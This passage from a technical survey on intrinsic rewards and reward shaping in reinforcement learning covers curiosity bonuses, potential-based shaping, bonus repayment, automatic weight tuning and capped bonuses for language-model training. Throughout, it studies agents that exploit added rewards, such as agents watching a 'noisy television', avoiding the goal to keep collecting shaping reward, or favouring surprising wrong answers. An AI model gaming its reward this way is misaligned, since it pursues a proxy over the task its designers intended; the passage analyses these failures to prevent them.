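Open-ended curiosity has a fifth condition, which is that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate. In the paper's example, two agents study a new material, and only the second is curious by the paper's definition. The first generates many different hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The second predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and uses the updated hypotheses to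 plan the next experiment.

Some training methods fail the first condition because their bonus depends on the model's own text. One bases its bonus on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. This bonus resembles the television's remote control in that the model can produce surprising text at any time without learning anything about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied answers are useful, for example in keeping the model from getting stuck on one approach.

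Amayuelas and colleagues largely grant that language models learn from their context, so their predictions improve during a task. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it loses the improvement when the context runs out. They also argue that when agents use tools to interact with the world, this isn't the same as improving a prediction. Reinforcement learning does change the model's weights, but normally between tasks, which is too late to guide the next action in the current one.

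This is partly a dispute about the word "curiosity". Under their definition, a plain count bonus isn't curiosity either, because it involves no predictions, yet it has the best guarantees of any signal here. The third condition matters more in practice, because an agent that produces a hundred varied experiments may never run the one that would settle the question.

The argument also doesn't show that language models can't be curious. Amayuelas and colleagues give WorldLLM as an example of a system that meets the first four conditions, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It keeps a written set of hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations, and rewards actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. This reward is again prediction error, and in WorldLLM it worked better than a reward for improvement, which was harder to estimate.

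They also propose tests that don't require access to the system's internals. To test whether an agent acts to learn, a researcher can offer it two actions that are about equally useful for the task, one more informative than the other. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action and lose that preference when the researcher switches off its intrinsic reward.

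## Adding intrinsic rewards without changing the goal

An agent that gets more reward from watching a noisy television than from reaching the goal has the same problem as the robot that shuttled back and forth for a bonus. Potential-based shaping solves the robot's problem, but the original theorem covers only added rewards that depend on the states before and after a move. Intrinsic rewards depend on much more than those two states. A count bonus for stepping into square B shrinks with each visit, even though the move is the same, and a prediction-error reward also depends on what the prediction model has learned so far.

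The usual precaution is to give the bonus a small weight, but the right weight varies from task to task. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several weights for the novelty bonus RND on Atari games. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. Researchers class *James Bond* as easy to explore, so how hard a game seems to explore is a poor guide to the weight it needs.

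### Learning as a decision problem

*BAMDP Shaping*, by Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, makes the theorem apply by enlarging the state to include the agent's whole history of states, actions and rewards. A count bonus then depends only on the state, because the counts can be computed from that history.

The agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities as it learns. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A policy for this larger problem chooses each action based on everything the agent has seen, so it amounts to a complete learning algorithm. The best policy is the algorithm that earns the most reward on average, including the reward it earns while learning. Bahrpeyma points out that a potential over changing beliefs is still a fixed function, with a larger state as its input.

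In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating earns 21 per step. There is a bush nearby. One time in ten, eating there earns 150 per step, and otherwise it earns nothing. Crossing between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. The caterpillar could instead cross, take one bite, and go back if the bush is bare. That plan is worth

−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600

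where 3,000 is the value of eating at a good bush forever, and 374 is the value of taking a useless bite and going back to the weed. The caterpillar should therefore investigate. With γ = 0.8, however, investigating is worth about 100 and staying is worth 105. The best learning algorithm then never visits the bush, even in the worlds where the bush is much better.

Many standard algorithms fail to investigate even at γ = 0.95. Lidayan and colleagues model them as comparing fixed policies under their current beliefs. Moving to the bush and staying there is worth only 280 on average, so such a learner stays on the weed. It ignores that it would change its policy after the first bite. An intrinsic reward can make up for the omitted value.

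They split the value of the agent's position into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the best learner could expect from the present situation if it had only its starting beliefs. The *value of information* is how much the agent's actual knowledge changes that expectation. On the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If the caterpillar learns that the bush is good, its prospects rise to 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. If it learns that the bush is bare, its prospects fall to 420, so the information is worth −180. Bad news has a negative value under this definition, but the average over both cases is about 62. The information from a random television channel is worth 0 because it doesn't change what the caterpillar should do.

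This split helps to predict when a bonus will mislead an agent. Count bonuses, prediction error and information gain all stand in for the value of information, and they fail where the agent can collect novelty or facts that don't help it earn more reward. A bonus for getting closer to the goal stands in for opportunity, as does a penalty for surprise, on the assumption that unpredictable places are dangerous. This penalty can usefully keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but if it also counts unpredictable adverts, the taxi will take needless detours around Times Square.

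### Potentials over the agent's history

A potential can now depend on the history h. The added reward at time t is

γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

where φ(h) is a number that says how promising the agent's situation and knowledge are. As in the original proof, these terms cancel over the agent's lifetime, leaving only −φ(h₀). Lidayan and colleagues prove that the best algorithm with this reward is therefore also the best without it, and that near-optimal algorithms stay near-optimal. They also prove the converse, that any other form of added reward will mislead the best algorithm in some set of possible worlds.

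The theorem is about whole learning algorithms, so it applies most directly to meta-learning, in which an outer program trains a learner. In a test by Lidayan and colleagues, the learner had ten pulls on two levers. One lever paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the learner didn't know which was which. Early in training, the outer program produced learners that switched levers too often. To discourage this, the researchers counted the pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, the outer program found good learners sooner and still reached the best strategy. When they used it directly as a reward, the outer program settled on learners that kept pulling the first lever that paid, even if it was the worse one.

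Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a further condition, because the learner compares policies over single runs rather than over its whole lifetime. After the shaping terms cancel, a run of N steps starting at time t still includes the term that Grześ identified, γ^N φ(h_{t+N}), which depends on the policy. For example, if φ is the latest prediction error, a policy can gain reward by ending the run in front of the television. Grześ would remove this advantage by setting the final potential to zero, but Lidayan and colleagues object that an agent doesn't lose its knowledge when a run ends.

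They require instead that φ never decreases and has an upper limit, so the potential must eventually level off. After that point, the policy with the highest shaped return can be only slightly worse than the best policy for the task, and the gap shrinks towards zero. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or whether the learner will find that policy.

Suppose there are 100 levers, only one gives the task reward, and the potential φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Trying a new lever raises φ by 1, which can happen only 100 times. In a test with 32 training runs, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without it, and still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. Agents that received a bonus for varied behaviour kept going back to the useless levers.

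The proof also assumes that all runs are equally long. With γ = 0.99, a potential φ that has levelled off at 10 still subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward on every step. This doesn't affect the choice between runs of equal length, but an agent could avoid some of the penalty by ending a run early. Adding the remaining shaping rewards on the last step, as though the run had continued with φ unchanged, removes this incentive.

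### The television and the hill

Lidayan and colleagues used these results to repair a curiosity reward. Their test world was a row of eight squares, where the agent started at square 0 and the task reward was at square 7. On squares 1 and 2, the agent could also "watch television", which moved it to one of those two squares at random, so no model could predict the result more than half the time. With a large enough weight on prediction error, the agent learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward.

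They replaced this reward with two potentials. One was an ordinary potential that marked squares as more or less familiar. The other was the highest accuracy that the agent's prediction model had reached so far on a fixed set of moves, smoothed over time. Watching television can't raise this accuracy for long. With both potentials, the agent found the task reward sooner than with no added reward and didn't get stuck at the television. Each potential also helped by itself.

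However, the first potential happened to point roughly towards the goal. Lidayan and colleagues set the familiarity values by hand, which made the potential 0 at the start, 1 on squares 1 to 3, and 3 on squares 4 to 7. The test shows that the repaired reward doesn't trap the agent, but it's weaker evidence that a repaired curiosity reward would speed up learning where novelty and progress are unrelated.

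Mountain Car is a better test of whether the form of the potential matters. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with three kinds of added reward, all using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- With the current distance as a direct reward, agents explored further up the slopes early on, but eventually learned to avoid the goal so they could keep collecting the reward.
- With the current distance as an ordinary potential, agents learned to reach the goal, but no faster than without it.
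- With the greatest distance so far as the potential, agents learned to reach the goal sooner.

This is probably because the car has to climb the opposite slope and roll back to gain speed. If it climbs 0.3 and rolls down again, the ordinary potential gives it a reward and then takes it back. The greatest distance so far stays at 0.3, so a potential based on it takes back almost nothing. This potential also rewards the agent for discovering how to climb higher, even when the car is back at the bottom.

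### Paying the bonus back

Finding a suitable potential takes thought, and many designers already have a bonus they want to use. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) automatically convert an existing bonus into a potential-based form. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of a run, when the method subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting.

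Suppose γ = 0.9 and a run has three steps, with bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. On the last step the agent loses

1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.79

Discounting reduces that to 1.45 at the start, which equals the combined value of the two bonuses. Every run therefore has a total intrinsic return of 0. The proof that this preserves the best policies requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Count bonuses, ICM and RND meet this condition, but empowerment generally doesn't.

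The deduction on the last step, which cancels the earlier bonuses, can be very large. In a run of 640 steps with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 615 on the last. The agent may learn that the places where runs end are terrible, even if one of them is the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus. The average intrinsic reward is then about 0 for both ordinary steps and last steps.

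They tested both versions on DoorKey, the puzzle with a key and a locked door. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of times the agent had visited a position in the current run. The counts reset with each run, so the bonus did not fade over training. Each table cell gives the number of training steps before the agent reliably solved the puzzle, followed by the average length of its runs after that.

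| Added reward | Weight 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Weight 0.02, γ = 0.995 | Weight 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million; 35.9 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million; 37.3 | 2.88 million; 60.5 | 6.07 million; 62.0 |
| Bonus with repayment | 2.29 million; 37.1 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Normalised, with repayment | 1.67 million; 36.4 | 1.67 million; 51.8 | 1.26 million; 51.2 |

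In the last two columns, the plain bonus kept agents wandering after they had learned the puzzle, and the normalised version removed much of this wandering. In the first column, the plain bonus did little damage, and agents learned fastest with it. Forbes and colleagues measured the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so this spread doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

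In Cliff Walking, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, agents with RND or the unnormalised version didn't learn to reach the goal. Agents with the normalised version did as well as those with no bonus. On a longer cliff, they earned significantly more than those with no bonus, but none of the agents learned to reach the goal reliably.

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues later extended the method to a wider family of conversions, called generalised reward matching, that includes repayment at the end as one case. They also proved that every potential-based addition belongs to this family. Some of the other conversions did better than both the original repayment and the plain bonus on the same two kinds of task.

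### Turning the bonus down automatically

Chen and colleagues keep the bonus in its original form and adjust its weight during training. They start from the constraint that an agent trained with the bonus must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without it. That policy's reward is unknown, so their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in.

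The policy with the bonus trains on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α is a number that the method adjusts by comparing the two policies. In simplified form, the update is

α ← α − β × (task return with bonus − task return without bonus)

Suppose α is 1 and the step size β is 0.1. If the policy with the bonus earns 6 and the policy without it earns 10, α rises to 1.4, and the task reward counts for more. If the policy with the bonus earns 13 instead, α falls to 0.7, and the bonus counts for more.

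For example, in a small navigation task, the goal was at the top of the map, and a corridor at the bottom contained dots that changed position every run, so they kept producing novelty. RND agents went after the dots and did worse than agents with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was still looking for the goal, and rose after about a million steps, once it had found the goal.

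Chen and colleagues then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, using RND as the bonus and PPO as the learner. Across all the games, they measured the probability that a run with one method would outscore a run with another. For RND against the task reward alone, this was 0.49, so the bonus made no difference overall. For EIPO, it was 0.65 against the task reward alone, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67, and 0.59 against a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. EIPO did about as well as RND on the games where RND had helped, so it improved the overall result without giving up the gains on hard games.

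This is much broader evidence than any of the potential-based methods have, but EIPO doesn't come with the same guarantee. Its constraint compares the agent with another policy that is still learning. If both policies miss the goal, they earn the same task reward and the constraint holds. EIPO also has its own settings, including the starting value of α and the step size. Chen and colleagues kept these two fixed across all games, but the gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with ICM. They suggest that ICM may be a worse bonus, or that the settings may have to match the bonus.

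### Capped bonuses for language models

Language-model trainers mostly limit the bonus directly. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that it finds surprising. Their bonus B is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the answer. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the task reward, κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus, and ω is a weight that usually falls during training. With κ = 3 and ω = 1, the bonus can't exceed a third of the task reward. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, a right answer ends up between 1 and 1.33, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67. Surprise can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

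The cap doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the most accurate method, though. Suppose a familiar method is right 60% of the time and earns no bonus, while an unusual method is right 55% of the time and always earns the full bonus. The familiar method earns an average reward of 0.2 and the unusual one 0.43, so the less accurate method earns more. If the model could answer every question correctly, every policy that was best for the total reward would also be best for the task. On hard problems, where it can't, the weights determine how much accuracy the model can give up for surprise and still increase its total reward.

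A filter would limit the bonus to answers that pass a check. The cap already works as a filter if wrong answers score 0, because a third of 0 is 0, so the model earns nothing for surprising wrong answers. But the unusual method in the example would still score higher, averaging 0.73 against 0.6.

GRPO's rescaling within each group weakens the cap further. Suppose all eight answers are right, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 and the others earn none. After rescaling, that answer scores the same as if it had been the only right one in the group. The cap limits the bonus as a share of the reward, but in groups like this one the bonus determines the whole update. If wrong answers score −1, the bonus also determines the update when every answer is wrong, and the model learns to favour the most surprising wrong answer.

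Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on maths problems and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks. Plain GRPO reached 48.2%, and so did GRPO with the bonus at a constant weight. Reducing the weight steadily gave 48.7%, and keeping it high before removing it abruptly gave 50.6%. They compared these schedules on the same benchmarks they used for their main result, so the best schedule's lead may be partly luck.

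The first attempt used a count bonus. It sorted answers into cells based on a numerical summary of their text and counted how often the model's answers fell into each cell. Most answers fell into the same few cells or their neighbours, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. Filtering out wrong answers wouldn't fix this, because the right ones would still share cells.

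For PPO, which trains a critic, Dai and colleagues used disagreement instead. They gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model for reaching points in an answer where the outputs disagreed. With 16 outputs, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. They proved that in a simplified class of problems, this disagreement approximates a count bonus with good theoretical guarantees about how efficiently an agent explores. The guarantees don't cover the caps and weights they added for language models.

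### Whether a harmless bonus can still help

Making a bonus harmless could also make it useless, as ordinary shaping is for R-max.

This is a serious problem for repayment at the end of a run. The repayment cancels the bonus over the whole run, so the bonus can help only until the agent learns this. Forbes and colleagues put the repayment at the end to make that take longer. They think agents in the first DoorKey setting may have learned to ignore the bonus too early, which would explain why the plain bonus was faster there. The bonus would have no effect on a learner that gives each run one undiscounted total, as the simplest form of GRPO does. Language-model trainers who use GRPO therefore can't simply replace their caps with this conversion.

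The results on *Montezuma's Revenge* also support the objection. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that earlier conversions failed in complex environments with extremely sparse rewards. It introduces ADOPS, which changes the bonus less often than they do. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonus separately, and ADOPS adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise change which action looks best.

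Suppose going to the goal is worth 1 in task reward and turning back is worth 0.81. If turning back also has an expected bonus of 0.1, its total is 0.91 and ADOPS doesn't change the bonus. If the expected bonus is 0.5, the total is 1.31, so ADOPS adjusts the bonus until going to the goal looks better again. Unlike the earlier conversions, this lets some actions keep a higher expected bonus than others. ADOPS did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* than both the plain bonus and the earlier conversions. But it relies on the agent's estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs to explore.

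A potential over the agent's history avoids part of the problem, because the agent doesn't have to be mistaken about what it will earn. A run that raises the greatest distance so far has a higher total than one that doesn't, and this advantage disappears only when there is nothing more to gain. In Mountain Car, the current distance and the greatest distance so far both left the goal intact when used as potentials, but only the greatest distance helped, so the guarantee that the goal stays the same didn't itself remove the benefit.

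The designer still needs a measure that rises with useful knowledge. If φ counts useless facts, it may not level off before training ends. A larger potential also takes longer to level off to within a given margin, although any size is safe in the end.

Removing the bonus before training ends gives the same kind of guarantee as PIES, and it also requires the agent to keep exploring enough afterwards to correct its estimates. The best schedule Dai and colleagues found removes the bonus this way.

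## When the training reward should differ from the goal

Exact shaping, repayment and fading bonuses all aim to leave the task's best policy unchanged. There are two serious arguments for giving up that aim. First, an agent too limited to find the best policy may do better at the task if it trains on a different reward. Second, the task reward may leave out something the designer wants, in which case the added term is meant to change the best policy.

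### Agents that can't find the best policy

The argument from limited agents has three premises:

- A designer should judge an agent by how well it does the task in the time it has, not by what it would do after unlimited training.
- Real agents have short lives, poor memories or wrong models of their surroundings, so they often miss the best policy for the reward they train on.
- What a limited agent learns depends on its reward, and a different reward may lead it to behaviour that scores better on the task.

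So the reward that trains such an agent best may have a different best policy from the task reward.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, state the optimal reward problem formally. For a given agent, the best training reward is the r that maximises

E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's whole history when it learns from r in an environment drawn from those the designer cares about. F(h) is the history's fitness, the designer's measure of success. The task reward is one of the candidates, so the best training reward does at least as well on average.

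Their first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contains food, but the agent has to open the box and eat on the next step, or the food disappears. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on each of 54,000 rewards that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of each box.

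The best reward gave 0.7 for a meal if both boxes were then open and 0.3 if only one was. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, which happens just after the agent opens it. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate more than agents with the best reward given only for eating. They went back and forth between the boxes, while the others mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average and is slower than walking to the other box.

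In a harder version, the boxes were empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life, so rewards for eating couldn't teach agents anything about food during that time. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. As a result, agents had already learned to reach and open the boxes when the food arrived.

Opening a box is only a means to a meal, and Marklund and colleagues showed that rewarding a means can go badly wrong. Doing so helped here because the search scored every reward by how many meals the agents ate. Some rewards made agents keep both boxes open even longer, but the search rejected those rewards because the agents ate less.

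The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which a bird looks for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of the world from experience and always follows the best plan in that model. But the model includes only what the bird can see now, not which corridors the bird has just checked.

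When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. With a weight of 0.989 on this bonus and 0.147 on eating, the bird ate 408.7 worms, or about one every 24 steps.

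Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because the bird always follows the best plan in its model and shaping leaves that plan unchanged, as it does for R-max. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the boxes. The effect of shaping fades as an agent learns, so in the harder version it might stop opening boxes before the food arrived.

When an agent's limitation is easy to fix, the designer should fix it instead of changing the reward. If the bird remembered which corridors it had checked, a reward for eating might be enough. The best training reward depends on the agent, and a more capable bird might do worse with the same bonus. But designers often can't remove every limitation, and the experiment shows how much a reward can compensate for one.

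The experiments also support Singh and colleagues' view that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. The same search, with the same measure of fitness, produced both a reward for eating and a reward for opening boxes. An animal also does not have to learn the value of exploring from food. Children explore very soon after birth, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating.

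Sutton and Barto advise against putting knowledge of how to reach a goal into the reward. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for someone writing rewards by hand. Their own rewards contain such knowledge and work well, but they found those rewards through a long search that tested every candidate against the goal.

### Searching for a reward automatically

Trying thousands of rewards one by one is practical only in tiny environments. In later methods, an inner loop trains an agent on a candidate reward, and an outer loop scores the agent on the task and adjusts the reward.

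Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine the task reward with a hint from the designer. The agent trains on

b(s, a) + w(s) × task reward + v(s) × hint

and the outer loop learns b, w and v. If the hint is misleading, it can reduce v to zero or make it negative. In a grid with a bonus of 50 for entering the centre and a reward of 100 at the goal, the method learned to penalise the agent for entering the centre.

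Retraining an agent to test every small change would be slow, so they calculate the effect instead. When the inner loop has settled, the average update to the policy is zero. After a small change to the reward, the policy has to change by just enough to bring the update back to zero:

change in policy = −H⁻¹A × change in reward

A measures how the reward's parameters affect the update, and H measures how the policy's parameters affect it. Combining A and H, then multiplying by the policy's effect on the task return, shows which way to adjust the reward.

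Many learned rewards could lead to the same policy, so the outer loop also subtracts a small penalty when the inner loop uses a high discount factor. In the six-square corridor, a very short-sighted agent learns little from a reward at the exit, but it can learn from an immediate reward for each step to the right. The penalty therefore favours rewards that give early feedback, as long as the policy still does well on the task.

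The table compares this method with two simpler ones. The hints rewarded actions that matched a good policy or a bad one, except that one Mountain Car hint rewarded speed. The best possible scores are about 500 in Cart Pole and 1 in Mountain Car.

| Training reward | Cart Pole, good hint | Cart Pole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
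| Task reward plus hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Task reward plus change in hint | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned combination was the only method that did well in every column, though simply adding a good hint worked slightly better in Cart Pole. Potential-based shaping did badly in the last row, but the test was unfair because it used a potential over actions without the correction that such potentials require. That omission would explain the reversed results in Cart Pole.

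A search can also overfit. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used four evolutionary algorithms to decide how the weights of three added rewards should change during training. One rewarded the agent for causing any change in its position, direction or load, one was a count bonus, and one rewarded it for being near the goal. The search trained a new agent on each schedule and scored that agent on the task reward alone. Every agent in the search used the same random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run, so the search could favour schedules that work well only with that seed.

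Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained agents with the winning schedules on ten seeds, including the one used in the search. On a small DoorKey puzzle, the four schedules averaged 0.67 to 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the task reward alone, a small gap relative to the variation between runs. On KeyCorridor, the task reward alone averaged 0.87, and the schedules averaged 0.90, 0.76, 0.27 and 0.27. Agents with the two worst schedules scored zero on seven of the ten seeds. The search on KeyCorridor had reached its best score in the first batch of candidates, so results from a single seed couldn't distinguish reliable schedules from lucky ones.

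An automatic search for a training reward can repeat the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in hand-tuned rewards, and it tries many more candidates. The main safeguard is to score each candidate reward on several seeds and environments, then test the best one on seeds and environments that the search never used.

The outer loop also has to train agents. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trained a small network to score a language model's answers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers from 64 auxiliary tasks. Adding this score to the usual reward raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. Chu presents the method as two nested loops, but it never trains a language model while learning the score, so it can't check which score produces the best model.

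Chu also claims that the score preserves the best policy because it is a sum of changes in potential from one token to the next. But the potentials of finished answers aren't zero, so the sum can favour some answers over others, which is the terminal-state problem that Grześ identified. The gain may be real, but the theorem doesn't show that the goal is unchanged.

Even a careful search can only be as good as its measure of success. Gupta and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot, treating forward movement as the task and a penalty for strong forces on the joints as a hint. When they quadrupled the penalty, only agents with a learned combination of the two made progress. That is a success if the penalty was only meant to help the robot learn to run. But if the designer wanted to protect the joints, nothing in the outer loop would stop the search from removing that protection.

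### Requirements missing from the task reward

The argument from unfinished goals also has three premises:

- A task reward usually covers what the designer can easily measure, such as a correct answer or a patient's survival.
- The designer also wants other things, and the best policy for the task reward may violate some of them.
- An added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can't correct this.

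So a term that supplies a missing requirement has to be able to change the best policy.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, is an example. During training on problems with checkable answers, the model tended to mix languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language and summed it with the reward for accuracy. The technical report, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports a slight drop in performance, which the company accepted because people found the reasoning easier to read. The added reward could not have served this purpose if it had preserved the best policy for accuracy alone.

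A defender of shaping can reply that readable reasoning should then be part of the task reward. Knox and colleagues recommend changing the task reward when the designer's view of the task changes. On this view, shaping is not to blame for preserving an incomplete goal.

This reply is right, but it makes the designer responsible for separating requirements from hints. Without a test for telling them apart, a designer could defend any ad hoc bonus by calling it part of the goal. A useful test is whether the term would still matter if the agent already did the original task perfectly. People would still want to read a perfect reasoner's work, so language consistency is a requirement. A robot that always finds the exit doesn't need to stay near it, so a reward for being close is a hint.

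In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) also say that whether to preserve the original policy depends on whether the designer's preferences are guidance or an additional requirement. Their method subtracts β times a KL divergence from the reward, where the divergence measures how far the distribution of an action's outcomes is from the preferred one.

In their example, one action earns 0 and matches the preferences exactly. Another earns 1 but always leads to an outcome that should happen only a quarter of the time. Its penalty is β log 4, so it is the better action until

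β = 1/log 4 ≈ 0.72

Above a certain weight on the preference, the agent gives up the whole task reward to satisfy it. This is a failure if the preference is only a hint, but the right result if it is a requirement that matters more than the reward.

Wu and colleagues also limit how much task reward the best policy can lose. If the penalty before weighting is never more than C at any step, the loss is at most

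βC/(1 − γ)

This limit can be too loose to help. In their main experiment, β was 0.01 and C was about 6.9, so with γ = 0.99 the limit would be about 6.9, but an agent could earn at most 1 in the puzzle.

That experiment used the DoorKey puzzle, with a penalty that grew with distance from the goal. After two million steps, agents succeeded 98% of the time with the penalty and 90.5% without it, averaged over three runs each, which is too few to establish the size of the gain. The penalty here is only a hint, because distance matters in this puzzle only as a way to reach the goal. The experiment also doesn't show whether the KL formula is better than a simple distance penalty, but Wu and colleagues plan to test this.

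Medicine gives stronger reasons to change the goal. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out that policy invariance is useful only if the original reward already defines ideal care. A reward for survival alone doesn't, because an agent could pursue survival through excessive treatment. Their reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ × treatment cost

where Φ is a health score based on vital signs and laboratory tests. The score counts old measurements for less and also changes with time, to discourage unnecessarily long stays in intensive care. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and a program selects one by comparing its totals with patient outcomes, the age of the measurements and the efficiency of treatment.

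The first part looks like potential-based shaping, but the health score it uses is part of the goal. As written, the formula has no separate reward for survival. If a patient's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and there is no discounting, the changes add up to 0.4, so the agent earns more for leaving the patient healthier. Exact shaping would set the final potential to zero. The changes would then add up to −0.4 whatever the agent did, and the best policy would be to avoid treatment. The designer therefore shouldn't cancel the health score's effect in this way.

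Xu and colleagues tested the method on records of treatment for sepsis, breathing failure and kidney failure. Their policies scored 60–77% higher than the clinicians' treatment on an estimate from those records. This is encouraging, but such estimates are least reliable where a policy departs from what clinicians did, and the researchers couldn't try the policies on patients.

### Weights and limits

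Once a requirement is part of the goal, the designer has to decide how to trade it off against everything else. The designer can penalize violations in a weighted sum, where large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty, or set an explicit constraint that limits how much violation is allowed.

Suppose a model can either mix languages in its reasoning, with 80% accuracy and 60% of its words in the target language, or keep to one language, with 78% accuracy and 98% target words. If the reward is accuracy plus w times the share of target words, keeping to one language earns more reward when w is above about 0.05. On harder problems, keeping to one language might reduce accuracy from 80% to 70%, which raises that threshold to about 0.26. A designer who chose w = 0.1 on the easier problems would then get mixed languages on the harder ones.

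The designer could instead require at least 95% target words and maximise accuracy within that limit. On both sets of problems, the best policy would keep to one language on about 92% of prompts. No fixed weight makes this mixture the only best policy, because any weight favours one of the two styles everywhere, except at the switching point, where every mixture is equally good.

An algorithm can enforce the limit by raising w when the share of target words is too low and lowering it when the share is higher than required. EIPO, the method by Chen and colleagues, adjusts its weight in a similar way to protect the task reward from an exploration bonus. The agent still trains on a sum, but the designer chooses the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight.

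Xu and colleagues say their treatment penalty comes from a constrained problem of this kind. With a fixed λ, however, a large enough improvement in the health score can justify any amount of treatment. A doctor may want that, but if there is a dose that no improvement could justify, a limit on the dose expresses the goal better.

A limit on an average allows serious violations in a few cases as long as the rest compensate. A limit can also be impossible to meet, and it does not reward doing better than required. A weight is better when the designer is willing to trade one good for another at a known rate.

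### What one number can't express

Abel and colleagues give another example of a goal that no single-step reward can express. An agent in a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes exactly those policies best, because the reward for a move can't depend on earlier moves.

If no reward can express a goal, adding more reward terms won't help, because their sum is still one number at each step. In the grid, it helps to add the agent's last direction to the state, so that a penalty for turning can express the rule.

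Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists in a small, known environment and to construct one if it does. This isn't enough for a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will work in, because a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes a more general result by Bowling and colleagues. If a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes, a single-step reward can capture it if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. One is that the designer can compare any two outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and justice have no common measure doesn't meet this condition, and putting weights on the two would impose a comparison that the person rejects.

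Another condition rules out some common attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of values for the prizes gives both preferred options the higher average value. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest considering other ways to state goals, including constraints, measures of risk and logical rules.

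These results show that a designer can't assume every goal has a perfect reward, but they don't show that a particular goal lacks one. They also don't address how rewards affect learning, so they don't justify a bonus added because training was slow.

### Whether people should design rewards at all

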